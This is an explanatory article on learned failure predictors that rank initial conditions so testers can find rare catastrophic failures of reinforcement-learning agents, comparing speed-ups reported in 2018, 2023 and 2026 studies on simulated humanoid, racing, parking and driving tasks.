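# Learned failure predictors for finding rare catastrophic failures of AI agents

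## Why does random testing miss rare catastrophic failures?

A learned failure predictor is a small statistical model that estimates how likely an AI agent is to fail from a given starting situation. Engineers use such predictors to test agents that drive cars or control robots, once those agents rarely fail. The tester scores many situations with the predictor and runs the agent only on the ones with the highest scores, rather than picking situations at random and waiting for a crash. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method at DeepMind, and software testing researchers have developed it since.

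### Agents, episodes and initial conditions

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher when the task is going better. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward.

An agent trains in episodes, each a complete run from a starting point to success, failure or a time limit. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) uses the example of an agent that controls the throttle and steering of a simulated car in a parking lot with 20 spaces. The agent loses reward in proportion to the car's distance from the target space, and loses much more if the car hits a parked car. The episode ends when the car is in the target space, hits something or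 time runs out.

An episode's initial condition is everything the tester sets before the episode starts. For parking, that means the target space, the spaces other cars occupy, and the position and heading of the agent's own car. Biagiola and Tonella use only initial conditions that an agent could in principle solve, so that failures are due to the agent rather than an impossible test. For example, the target space can't already contain a parked car.

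During training, the agent encounters thousands of different initial conditions, which keeps it from memorising a single one. Engineers save copies of the agent, called checkpoints, as it trains. The training software can also keep a training log, which records each episode's initial condition and outcome, and sometimes every step in between. Failures are frequent early in the log and become rarer later. The agent under test, whose failures the tester is looking for, is usually the last or best checkpoint.

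In this literature, a catastrophic failure is a yes-or-no event. Uesato and colleagues used two simulated tasks. In a racing game, any collision with a wall was a failure. In the other task, a humanoid had to stay standing, and it failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. Severity does not matter, so a scrape along the wall is as much a failure as a head-on crash, and a stumble that the humanoid recovers from is a success.

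Some notation helps from here on. Write *x* for the initial condition, which the tester controls, and *z* for all the chance that remains, in the simulator and in the agent's own behaviour, which the tester neither sees nor controls. The outcome *c*(*x*, *z*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Because of *z*, the same initial condition can end in a fall on one run and not on the next, so each *x* has a failure probability:

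*f*(*x*) = P(*c*(*x*, *Z*) = 1)

In their two simulators with this kind of randomness, Biagiola and Tonella ran each initial condition ten times and counted it as a failure if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. The base failure rate *p* is the share of randomly drawn episodes in which the agent fails. It equals the average of *f*(*x*) over initial conditions drawn from their usual distribution, *p* = E[*f*(*X*)].

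The average failure probability *p* can be very low even when the agent fails fairly often from a few initial conditions. Suppose that one initial condition in a thousand has a failure probability of 0.1 and that the agent never fails from the rest. Then *p* is 1 in 10,000, and a tester who draws initial conditions at random needs 10,000 episodes on average to see a failure. A tester who knew which initial conditions were bad, and tested only those, would need ten on average. A predictor can save test runs only because *f*(*x*) varies between initial conditions.

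### The cost of waiting

Random testing means drawing initial conditions from their usual distribution, running the agent on each and counting failures. If each episode fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* episodes all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The average wait for a first failure is 1/*p* episodes, but a tester who stops after that many still has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 3/*p* episodes, because *e*^(−3) is about 0.05. (The appendix to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* mistakenly puts the chance of seeing no failures after 2/*p* episodes at over half; the formula gives about 14%.) After *n* episodes without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*.

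Uesato and colleagues trained five agents on the humanoid task, and the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/*p* rule, a tester needs about 330,000 random episodes to be 95% sure of seeing it fall. That is more than the agent used to learn the task (fewer than 300,000), and few people test for as long as they train. A test of 10,000 episodes, which would look thorough on most projects, has a 91% chance of finding no falls. The researchers knew the true rate only because they ran five million random episodes per agent, enough to see about 45 falls at that rate.

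Testers also can't choose between agents on the basis of random testing if none of them fail. In another experiment, Uesato and colleagues randomly tested 50 checkpoints of the humanoid agent, with a budget of about 500,000 episodes, and 36 never failed. Testers could not tell which of the 36 was safest, even though their true failure rates differed. Choosing the last checkpoint would not have solved the problem, because it was not reliably the safest.

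Outside a simulator, this much testing becomes impractical. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that judges one at-fault accident to outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its car is worth deploying only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles. By the 3/*p* rule, the company would need to drive about 300 million miles without an at-fault accident to show that.

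Real safety targets require testing on the same scale. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the exact form of the rule, *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *n* is the number of failure-free miles needed, *C* is the desired confidence and *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a failure. At the time, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous car does no worse, its makers would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

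The benchmark has hardly changed. *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. Driverless mileage has grown a great deal, and by June 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. Waymo can show a statistically significant drop in crashes that injure someone, because those are fairly common, but it says it still has too few miles for such a result on deaths. The figure of 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies and that the same system drives every mile, whereas Waymo's total combines many software releases.

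### Why ordinary search does not help much

Optimisation methods can search for failures directly, but they need a graded measure of how badly the agent did. They alter the initial condition slightly, run the agent, and keep the change if the agent did worse. With a pass-or-fail outcome, nearly every initial condition passes, and so do its neighbours, so the results don't indicate which changes bring the agent closer to failure.

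The cross-entropy method, a standard tool for studying rare events, has the same difficulty. It draws a batch of initial conditions, keeps those that came closest to failure, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. About nine in ten batches of 10,000 humanoid poses would contain no fall, and all the passes would score the same. Uesato and colleagues estimated that the method would need significantly more than 300,000 episodes to find a useful distribution. They also could not simply train a predictor on the finished agent's test record, because 300,000 random episodes would contain only about three falls.

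One partial solution is to replace the pass-or-fail outcome with a near-miss score, a continuous measure of how close an episode came to failure. For a car, this might be its greatest distance from the centre of the track. Biagiola and Tonella use such scores for agents whose training logs hold very few failures, in one case only 13. A search can then move towards failure by looking for episodes with worse scores. But someone has to design the score for each task, and it helps only where the near misses resemble the failures. A car that cuts every corner may repeatedly come close to the edge there without leaving the road, then crash somewhere else for an unrelated reason.

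### Cheap scores, expensive runs

A failure predictor is useful because running it takes fewer resources than running the agent. A humanoid episode took about two and a half seconds to simulate, judging by the 77 hours that Uesato and colleagues report as the average wait for a failure under random testing. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a single simulator run at up to tens of seconds. A road test requires a real car and a human test driver.

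Scoring an initial condition usually only requires passing a few dozen numbers through a small neural network. For each humanoid test, Uesato and colleagues scored 10,000 randomly drawn poses and ran the agent only on the one with the highest score. Their timings imply that the whole cycle took about eleven seconds, with each score taking less than a millisecond. The predictor learns from earlier checkpoints' failures, which are already in the training log, so its data need not require any extra runs.

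The tester still runs the agent on whatever the predictor selects, and records a failure only if the agent fails in that run. A false alarm therefore wastes one episode and does no other harm. A missed failure is harder to notice, because if the predictor gives a dangerous initial condition a low score, the tester never runs the agent on it.

### Precision, recall and AUPRC

Two standard measures, precision and recall, track these two mistakes. Precision is the share of the selected initial conditions that fail. Recall is the share of all failures that the selection includes. When the tester runs everything selected, precision equals the hit rate, which is the share of test episodes that end in failure.

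Take 1,000 initial conditions, of which 4 would make the agent fail, so that the base failure rate is 0.4%. A predictor ranks them from riskiest to safest, and the four failures turn up in places 1, 4, 10 and 40. What the tester gets depends on how far down the list the testing goes:

| Episodes run, from the top | Failures found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
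| 10 | 3 | 30% | 75% |
| 40 | 4 | 10% | 100% |

Accuracy would be a useless measure here, since a model that predicted a pass every time would be right in 99.6% of cases. Biagiola and Tonella care more about precision than recall, on the grounds that a search for failures can miss some but should not waste runs on false alarms. They picked the classifier with the highest precision among those with a recall of at least 10%. For parking, that classifier had a precision of 24% and a recall of 17%.

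Those figures depend on which cutoff the tester chooses. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, covers every possible cutoff. One common way to compute it is to average the precision at each point in the ranking where a failure appears, which in the example gives (1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1)/4 = 0.475. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking has an expected precision of 0.004 at every cutoff, and over a large set of cases its AUPRC is about the base failure rate. A predictor with a low AUPRC can therefore still be useful. On a parking task where the agent failed in 1.4% of cases, the best predictor that Xu and colleagues tested scored 0.120, between eight and nine times the score expected from a random ranking.

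Many papers also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure ranks above a randomly chosen pass. Random guessing scores 0.5, whatever the base failure rate. The ranking in the table has a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.989, but a tester who wants to find all four failures must also check 36 passes. Xu and colleagues use AUPRC as their main measure because it penalises passes that rank among the failures.

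The drawback of AUPRC is that it changes with the base failure rate. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows how precision at a fixed recall changes as one class becomes rarer. Suppose the agent in the example improves until only 4 initial conditions in 10,000 make it fail, while the predictor stays just as good at telling failures from passes. To catch all four, the tester now has to run about 365 episodes instead of 40, and precision drops from 10% to about 1%. An AUPRC measured on an agent that fails in one episode out of ten is therefore a poor guide to the precision to expect on one that fails once in 100,000.

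## How can a model learn to predict failures that almost never happen?

An agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes fails too rarely to provide enough examples for training a predictor. Its earlier checkpoints fell far more often, and the training log already records those falls. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained their predictor on the failures of these weaker agents, which they called a continuation approach. In numerical mathematics, a continuation method solves an easy version of a problem and carries the solution over to harder versions. Here, the easy version is predicting when a weaker agent will fail.

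### From training log to predictor

The method needs one record for each training episode, containing the initial condition *x*, some information *a* about the checkpoint that was acting, and the outcome *y* (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass).

For *a*, Uesato and colleagues used two numbers, training progress and exploration noise. Training progress is the current training iteration divided by the total, so it runs from 0 to 1. Exploration noise is the random disturbance an agent adds to its actions during training so that it tries things it would otherwise never do. Many copies of the humanoid trained in parallel, with noise standard deviations evenly spaced from 0 to 0.4. A copy with a lot of noise may fall because of a random jerk, so its falls are weaker evidence of a flaw in the policy. Giving the predictor the noise level, divided by the maximum, lets it partly separate falls caused by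 noise from falls caused by flaws in the policy.

The next step is to discard the episodes from the start of training. Uesato and colleagues kept the last 200,000 of the humanoid's roughly 275,000 episodes, and the last 150,000 episodes for the racing game. Early in training, the humanoid falls from practically any pose, so its falls don't show which poses are dangerous.

They then fitted a classifier to the remaining records. It takes *x* and *a* together and outputs a number *f*(*x*, *a*) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the classifier to minimise the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the log:

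loss = −[*y* log *f*(*x*, *a*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *f*(*x*, *a*))]

If the classifier outputs 0.01, its loss is about 0.01 if the episode was a pass and 4.6 if it was a failure. The average loss is lowest when each output equals the true failure probability, so the classifier can learn to estimate probabilities from individual passes and failures without seeing any initial condition twice. The humanoid's starting poses came from a pool of 60 million, so exact repeats were unlikely and the classifier had to combine evidence from similar poses.

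To use the predictor, the tester fixes *a* at the values for the agent under test and varies only *x*. For the final checkpoint running without noise, progress is 1 and the noise level is 0. The log may contain hardly any failures at those settings, so the scores are largely extrapolated from weaker and noisier agents. Using these scores still cut the median number of episodes needed to find a humanoid fall from about 110,000 to 33.

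### Why a weaker agent's failures are informative

There is no guarantee that two agents will fail in the same places. The most favourable case for the method is a failure probability that splits into two factors:

*f*(*x*, *a*) = *g*(*x*)*h*(*a*)

Here *g*(*x*) is how dangerous the initial condition *x* is for any agent, and *h*(*a*) is how prone the agent *a* is to failing. If a twisted starting pose has a *g* fifty times that of an upright one, every checkpoint is fifty times as likely to fall from the twisted pose as from the upright one, whether it falls from the twisted pose half the time or once in a thousand tries.

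A tester who ranks initial conditions for one agent needs only *g*, because *h*(*a*) multiplies every score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. The predictor could overestimate the agent's overall failure rate a thousandfold and still rank the initial conditions correctly.

Under the same assumption, a failure is equally informative about *g* whichever agent it came from. By Bayes' rule, the initial conditions behind agent *a*'s failures have the distribution

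P(*x* | failure, *a*) = P(*x*)*g*(*x*)*h*(*a*) / (E[*g*(*X*)]*h*(*a*)) = P(*x*)*g*(*x*) / E[*g*(*X*)]

and *h*(*a*) cancels. Two hundred falls by a weak humanoid would include the same proportion of twisted poses, on average, as two hundred falls by a strong one.

Failures take much longer to collect from an agent that rarely fails. An agent that fails once in 100 episodes produces 200 failures in about 20,000 episodes, which takes 14 hours of simulation at two and a half seconds per humanoid episode. If it fails once in 100,000 episodes, the same number of failures takes about 20 million episodes, or 19 months.

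This comparison assumes that how much a predictor can learn from a log depends on the number of failures, not the number of episodes. Statistical theory supports this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Wang (2020) proved in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that when events are rare, the variance of the fitted parameters is inversely proportional to the number of events, not the size of the whole dataset. Discarding some non-events may lose no precision. A neural network is more complicated, but it also has few failures to learn from. Identifying which inputs matter is particularly difficult, and *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models* (2026) attributes this mainly to how little information the few events contain. A humanoid pose in Biagiola and Tonella's tests has 47 inputs, and a handful of falls would provide little evidence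 about which inputs contributed to them.

The factorisation can't hold for every agent, because probabilities can't exceed 1. If the twisted pose is fifty times as dangerous as the upright one, an agent that falls from the upright pose 10% of the time would have to fall from the twisted pose 500% of the time. Agents early in training break the formula this way, which is another reason to drop the earliest data. Applying the formula to the odds, *f*/(1 − *f*), removes this limit, and the ranking argument still holds. For rare failures, the two versions are almost the same.

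If the factorisation held exactly, the predictor would not need any information about the checkpoint. As long as training draws its initial conditions in the same way throughout, the failure rate at *x* in the pooled log is *g*(*x*) times an average of *h*, which gives the same ranking as *g*(*x*) alone. The progress and noise inputs help when the agent's weaknesses change. For example, a humanoid might at first fall from poses that lean backwards, then learn to recover from those but keep falling from twisted ones. A predictor trained on the pooled log without these inputs would keep directing the tester to the backward-leaning poses. One that also receives training progress can learn to lower their scores for late checkpoints, mostly from late passes, which are plentiful. A few hundred passes are enough to show that a 20% failure rate has dropped, but not whether it has dropped to one in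 1,000 or one in 100,000.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) gives some evidence that real agents share weaknesses. It compared agents trained with different algorithms on three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Within each task, the agents' failures formed blocks where one would expect them from the nature of the task. This is encouraging because agents trained with different algorithms have less in common than two checkpoints of one agent. But some isolated failures fell outside the blocks, and a *g* learned from other agents may well miss those.

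### The two original models

For the racing game, Uesato and colleagues used an ordinary small neural network, with four layers of 32 units and a single output between 0 and 1. Its input is twelve numbers that describe the positions and curvatures of points along the track. With so few inputs, the network has fewer than 4,000 adjustable weights, and it took four and a half minutes to train on one graphics processor.

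Practising on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test made the driving agent about twenty times less likely to crash, but it also meant that difficult tracks were overrepresented in the agent's log. This should do the predictor little harm, because it estimates the chance of a crash on a given track, which doesn't depend on how often such tracks appear in the log, and the extra crashes may even have helped.

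Failures of the best humanoid agents were so rare that Uesato and colleagues chose a different design, to get more out of each one. It is a simplified version of an existing architecture called a differentiable neural dictionary, and it works much like a nearest-neighbour lookup:

1. A one-layer network converts the pose and checkpoint information into a point in a 16-dimensional space.
2. The model retrieves the 32 nearest points from the training log, along with their outcomes.
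3. Each neighbour gets a weight *w* = exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is its distance from the new point. (The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would give the most distant neighbours the most weight.)
4. The score is a weighted share of failures among the neighbours, adjusted by a pseudocount *b*:

*f* = (*b* + *F*) / (2*b* + *W*)

*F* is the total weight of the neighbours that failed, and *W* is the total weight of all 32 neighbours. The pseudocount acts like a small amount of imaginary data, half failures and half passes. Training sets the pseudocount's value and shapes the 16-dimensional space so that distance reflects the features that matter for falling.

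This design helps because a single recorded fall directly raises the score of every pose close to it. If *b* = 0.1 and all 32 neighbours lie at a distance of 1, each has a weight of about 0.61. The score is then 0.005 if none of them fell and 0.036, seven times as high, if one did.

Far from the data, the score depends mostly on the pseudocount. With all 32 neighbours at a distance of 4, each weight is about 0.0003, and the score is 0.47 even if every neighbour passed. As the distance grows, *F* and *W* both go to zero and the score approaches *b*/2*b*, or one half. That is far too high an estimate for an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes, though it is reasonable as a statement of ignorance. When candidates are ranked, an unfamiliar pose would rank above nearly every familiar one. The effect was probably limited in Uesato and colleagues' tests, because the candidate poses came from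 the same pool as the training poses, so few of them should have been far from everything in the log. The problem would arise more often in a search that builds its own unusual poses.

The humanoid model took 50 minutes to train. The researchers chose the number of neighbours and the number of layers in the driving network by checking predictions against held-out training episodes. They did not tune either model on how well it found failures in the finished agent, because a tester in the real world would have no such failures to tune on.

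### Training on a few hundred failures

Most projects have much smaller logs than DeepMind's. Biagiola and Tonella built their testing tool, Indago, using logs of about 7,000 to 11,000 episodes for three tasks: parking, a walking humanoid and a car that drives along a track. They trained each agent until it succeeded in 100 consecutive episodes. After they removed the first 30% of each log, 206 failures remained for parking, 270 for the humanoid and 194 for driving.

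Indago's predictor receives only the initial condition and the outcome. It has no input for training progress, so in effect it relies on the agent's weaknesses staying the same throughout the part of the log it uses. It also has no input for noise, so it can't discount failures caused by the random actions an agent takes while exploring. Biagiola and Tonella acknowledge that some logged failures may have this cause, but they argue that a search needs only rough guidance.

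The predictor is a neural network with one to four hidden layers of 32 units. Biagiola and Tonella kept it small because they had little data and because an initial condition is only 24 or 47 numbers. A bigger network would probably memorise the log, and it would be slower to query thousands of times during a search. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella changed the search method in *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) but kept the same kind of small classifier, trained on at most 10,000 logged episodes.

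With so few failures in the log, a classifier can achieve a low average loss by giving everything a low score. Biagiola and Tonella countered this by multiplying the loss on each episode by a class weight:

weight = *N* / (2 × number of episodes with that outcome)

where *N* is the total number of episodes. In a log of 10,000 episodes with 200 failures, each failure has a weight of 25 and each pass a weight of about 0.51. The two groups then contribute equally to the loss, as if half of all episodes had failed.

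The weights also inflate the classifier's scores, so the scores are no longer estimates of the probability of failure. In this example the weights multiply the odds of failure by 49, so a well-fitted classifier gives a score of 50% to an initial condition with a 2% chance of failure, and 84% to one with a 10% chance. The order of the scores stays the same, which is enough for ranking candidates. Xu and colleagues train their model on extra copies of failures, which distorts its scores in a similar way, and they also use only the order.

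It is less clear that the classifier learns anything more from weighting, because weighting adds no new failures. Wang found that duplicating rare events can make a logistic regression's estimates less precise. Weighting probably helps in practice by keeping thousands of easy passes from dominating the training of a small network.

Discarding more of the early data leaves failures that better resemble those of the finished agent, but fewer of them. Biagiola and Tonella tried nine cutoffs, from 5% to 80% of the log, with each of four network depths, and trained every combination ten times, for 360 training runs per task. As in the earlier parking example, they wanted the highest precision with a recall of at least 10%.

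| Task | Early data discarded | Hidden layers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 50% | 4 | 24% | 17% |
| Humanoid | 10% | 1 | 62% | 48% |
| Driving | 30% | 4 | 25% | 12% |

The best cutoff ranged from 10% to 50%, so a tester has no standard value to use on a new task. For parking and driving, about three in four predicted failures were false alarms, and the classifier missed more than four in five actual failures. A precision of 24% would still be useful if it carried over to a finished agent that almost never fails.

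The classifier's measured performance probably would not fully carry over to the finished agent. Biagiola and Tonella measured precision and recall on a random tenth of the log, after removing only the first 5%. Most of the failures in that sample must come from agents weaker than the finished one, so the table shows how well the classifier predicts the failures of past agents. When Xu and colleagues re-ran logged parking episodes with the finished agent, it passed roughly 60% of those recorded as failures. Biagiola and Tonella also appear to have picked the best of the 360 runs using the same sample on which they report its results, which tends to overstate how well the chosen run performs.

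A recorded failure can still be useful training data even if the finished agent now passes in the same situation. If the agent has become less likely to fail by a similar amount everywhere, the old failure still identifies a situation where failure is relatively likely. It misleads the predictor only if the agent has improved more in that situation than in others.

### Near-miss scores

Sometimes even the early part of the log has too few failures. Biagiola and Tonella created this situation by training a second set of agents on easier versions of the tasks, such as parking in an empty lot. After they removed the first 30% of each log, only 17 failures remained for parking and 13 for driving. The humanoid's log still had 318, because that agent's performance dipped partway through training.

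Biagiola and Tonella replaced the classifier with a regressor, a network that predicts a continuous quantity, and trained it on near-miss scores. Only 13 of the 1,445 episodes in the driving log were failures, so a classifier had few examples of what it was meant to predict. A near-miss score measures how close the car came to failing, which lets the regressor learn from every episode. The scores range from 0, a failure, to 1, as far from failure as possible. The regressor is trained to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the recorded score, and the search then looks for initial conditions with low predicted scores.

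Each task needed its own score:

- **Driving:** the car's greatest distance from the centre of the track, which directly measures how close it came to leaving the road.
- **Humanoid:** the smallest margin between the height of the robot's abdomen and the limits that define a fall. A robot that sags and recovers scores worse than one that stays upright throughout.
- **Parking:** the length of the episode. A car that takes a long time to park has presumably struggled, and running out of time is one way to fail.

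Near misses are also uncommon, since most episodes pass comfortably, so the regressor also tends to predict the usual outcome every time. Biagiola and Tonella therefore gave more weight to episodes with rarer scores. They measured rarity by counting how often each range of scores occurred and smoothing the counts across neighbouring ranges.

The parking score, based on episode length, is the weakest of the three. Biagiola and Tonella point out that an episode may be long just because the car started far from its space. Episode length also doesn't account for the other way to fail, which is to hit a parked car. A car that parks quickly but comes within a centimetre of its neighbour is scored as safe. The smallest gap between the car and any obstacle would capture that danger, but would miss a car that wanders in open space until time runs out. Designing a good score requires knowing in advance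 how the agent is likely to fail, and a tester searching for unknown failures may not know that.

The choice between a classifier and a regressor depends on how many failures the log contains. In Biagiola and Tonella's tests, near-miss scores helped for driving and the humanoid but made no difference for parking. Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on logs with 132 to 836 failures, and the classifier ranked failures better on all three tasks. A near-miss score also reduces a whole episode to one number, whereas Xu and colleagues' own predictor learns from every recorded step and simulates the episode from start to finish.

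## How many test runs does a failure predictor save?

Failure predictors have reduced the number of test runs needed to find a failure by factors ranging from about 3,100 to 1, which is no reduction. Uesato and colleagues measured the largest reduction on a humanoid that had to stay standing. Biagiola and Tonella used the same rule to choose test episodes for a humanoid that had to walk, and found no more failures than with random testing.

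### Candidate ranking

Suppose first that a tester had a perfect predictor, which gave the true failure probability *f*(*x*) of every initial condition *x*. The tester would find a failure fastest, on average, by running the agent repeatedly from the initial condition with the highest *f*(*x*), because no other initial condition is more likely to produce one. If the humanoid has a one in four chance of falling when it starts from its worst pose, the first fall takes four episodes on average.

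With a learned predictor, this plan can go badly wrong. The highest score may be a mistake, and if the humanoid never falls from that pose, the tester will repeat it for ever. Uesato and colleagues used a more cautious rule, candidate ranking, which draws fresh candidates for every episode:

1. Draw *n* initial conditions at random from their usual distribution.
2. Score all of them with the predictor.
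3. Run the agent once, from the one with the highest score.
4. If the agent passes, discard the whole batch and start again.

A wrong score now wastes one episode instead of the whole search. Passes don't change the rule, so every round has the same chance of ending in a failure, the hit rate *h*. The expected number of episodes to a first failure is therefore 1/*h*.

The more the tester trusts the predictor, the larger *n* can be. With *n* = 1, the rule is random testing. With *n* = 10,000, the agent runs only from poses with roughly the top 0.01% of scores, and if the predictor is wrong about those poses, its accuracy on others helps little.

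A tester who doubts the predictor can alternate, running one random episode for each episode that the predictor selects. Even if the predictor is worthless, alternating takes at most about twice as many episodes to find a failure as random testing alone.

### The 2018 results

The racing agents drove in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, on tracks built from random waypoints. The humanoid task used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and a body with 21 degrees of freedom. The researchers took the humanoid's starting poses from random moments in 100,000 runs of another trained agent. They left out the first ten seconds of each run and every run that ended in a fall, so a competent agent had stayed upright from every starting pose.

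Uesato and colleagues trained five agents for each task. They ran 20,000 episodes per agent with candidate ranking and compared the results with random testing. At the median humanoid agent's hit rate, 20,000 episodes would produce about 600 falls. The table gives the median number of episodes to the first failure, with the range over the five agents in brackets.

| Task | Random testing | Candidate ranking | Speed-up |
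|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) | 198 (65–250) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 (2,100–3,800) |

Each speed-up is the median of the five agents' individual ratios, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the two medians beside it. The predictor cut the number of episodes needed by a factor of at least 65 for every agent. For a 95% chance of seeing the median humanoid fall, a tester needs about 100 episodes with the predictor instead of 330,000.

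The saving in time is smaller, because training the predictor takes time too. For the humanoid, the wait for a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, which Uesato and colleagues count as a 61-fold gain after adding 70 minutes of training. (Their appendix gives the training time as 50 minutes, which would make the gain about 80-fold.)

Most of that time goes to training the predictor, which happens only once. Finding ten humanoid falls would take a little over two hours, including training, compared with 770 hours by random testing. That would be a speedup of about 350 times.

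The humanoid results come from unusually reliable agents. Uesato and colleagues wanted to know whether the method works when failures are very rare, so they tested each agent's safest-looking checkpoint instead of its last. They chose it using failure rates estimated with the predictor's help. In their experiment on choosing between checkpoints, the last one fell about once in 50,000 episodes and the selected one about once in 100,000. If candidate ranking had needed as many episodes on the last checkpoint as on the selected one, the speed-up would have been about half as large, but still well over a thousandfold.

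They had also trained both agents in ways that made failures rarer. Learning partly from 1,000 demonstrations by another agent cut the humanoid's falls about fourfold, and practicing on sharper turns cut the racing agent's crashes about twentyfold.

### The ceiling on a speed-up

These choices matter because the base failure rate *p* limits how large a speed-up can be. Random testing takes 1/*p* episodes on average to reach a failure, and testing with a predictor takes 1/*h*. So

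speed-up = (1/*p*) / (1/*h*) = *h*/*p*

The hit rate can't exceed 1, so the speed-up can't exceed 1/*p*. If an agent fails once in 50 episodes, even a perfect predictor can shorten the search by a factor of at most 50. Without the practice on sharper turns, the racing agent would have crashed about that often, so a 198-fold speed-up would have been impossible.

Chance can lower the maximum speed-up further, because the hit rate can't exceed the failure probability of the worst initial condition, which may be well below 1. If the humanoid falls from its worst pose only one time in four, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(4*p*).

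A predictor can have a larger speed-up but a lower hit rate. One in five selected racing episodes ended in a crash, while one in 33 selected humanoid episodes ended in a fall. The humanoid's speed-up was still about sixteen times larger, because its falls under random testing were about a hundred times rarer than the racing agent's crashes. It is therefore hard to judge a predictor by its speed-up without knowing the base failure rate.

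A low base failure rate allows a large speed-up but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose further training halves *f*(*x*) everywhere. The base failure rate and the hit rate both halve, so the speed-up stays the same even though the maximum possible speed-up doubles. The speed-up grows only if training removes the failures from most initial conditions and leaves a few failure-prone ones for the predictor to find.

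### How many candidates to draw

The number of candidates also limits the speed-up. In a batch of *n* random poses, the failure probabilities add up to *np* on average. The tester runs only one pose from the batch, so the hit rate can't exceed *np*, and the speed-up can't exceed *n*. With 10,000 candidates per episode, no predictor could have given the humanoid a speed-up above 10,000.

Uesato and colleagues used 1,000 candidates for racing and 10,000 for the humanoid. They did not tune these numbers, because a tester with a fixed budget who wants to find a single failure could not tune them either. Afterwards they tried ten times fewer candidates and ten times more.

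| Task | Candidates per episode | Median episodes to a first failure | Range over five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 100 | 23 | 4–61 |
| Racing | 1,000 | 5 | 3–11 |
| Racing | 10,000 | 3 | 2–6 |
| Humanoid | 1,000 | 173 | 57–220 |
| Humanoid | 10,000 | 33 | 19–56 |
| Humanoid | 100,000 | 11 | 7–25 |

With 1,000 candidates, the humanoid's speed-up was about 640 out of a possible 1,000. This means that, averaged over many batches, the highest-scoring pose accounted for roughly two-thirds of the failure probability in its batch. The risk of failure must have been concentrated in a few poses, and the predictor was good at identifying them.

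Each increase in the number of candidates helped, but the second helped less than the first. In racing, there was little left to gain because one in five selected episodes already ended in a crash. The humanoid results suggest that the predictor's ranking was useful even among the top 0.001% of poses.

But scoring takes time too. The reported times imply that drawing and scoring 10,000 poses took about eight seconds, roughly three times as long as a humanoid episode. If that time grows in proportion to *n*, finding a fall would have taken about 16 minutes with 100,000 candidates per episode, compared with 6 minutes with 10,000 and 10 minutes with 1,000. The untuned setting of 10,000 was therefore the fastest of the three, although it used three times as many episodes as 100,000 did. By the same arithmetic, 100,000 candidates become worthwhile once an episode lasts longer than about half a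 minute, as a test on a physical robot often would.

### Smaller gains in later studies

Biagiola and Tonella compared candidate ranking, which they call sampling, with random testing on their parking, humanoid and driving tasks. Before each test, the program drew and scored candidates for 5 seconds, or 30 seconds for driving, instead of drawing a fixed *n*. In 100 tests, candidate ranking found 13 failures in parking, 1 in the humanoid task and 5 in driving, averaged over ten repetitions. Random testing found about 1 in each.

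One failure in 100 random tests implies a base failure rate of about 1%, so a predictor could speed up the search for failures on these tasks by a factor of at most about 100, not thousands. That rate is consistent with Biagiola and Tonella's rule of ending training after 100 successes in a row, because such a streak shows only that an agent fails less than about 3% of the time.

The factors of 13, 1 and 5 are also rough, because the paper rounds its averages to whole numbers. Averages of 0.6 and 1.4 failures would both appear as 1. Rounding may explain why candidate ranking and random testing both show an average of 1 failure on the humanoid task, although Biagiola and Tonella write that candidate ranking found significantly more failures on all three tasks. Any difference hidden by rounding would be less than one extra failure in 100 tests.

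Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same three tasks. They drew a single pool of 3,000 candidates and ran the agent once from each of the 50 with the highest scores. With a classifier like Indago's, these 50 runs found an average of 2.0 new failures in parking, 11.6 in the humanoid task and 4.2 in driving. Fifty random tests found 0.5 in parking, at most 4 in the humanoid task and fewer than one in driving.

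The next table compares the results from Uesato and colleagues (2018), Biagiola and Tonella (2023) and Xu and colleagues (2026). The ceiling is 1/*p*.

| Task | Failures under random testing | Hit rate with ranking | Speed-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, 2018 | 0.1% | 20% | 198 | 1,000 |
| Humanoid, 2018 | 0.0009% | 3% | 3,100 | 110,000 |
| Parking, 2023 | about 1% | 13% | about 13 | about 100 |
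| Humanoid, 2023 | about 1% | about 1% | about 1 | about 100 |
| Driving, 2023 | about 1% | 5% | about 5 | about 100 |
| Parking, 2026 | 1% | 4% | 4 | 100 |
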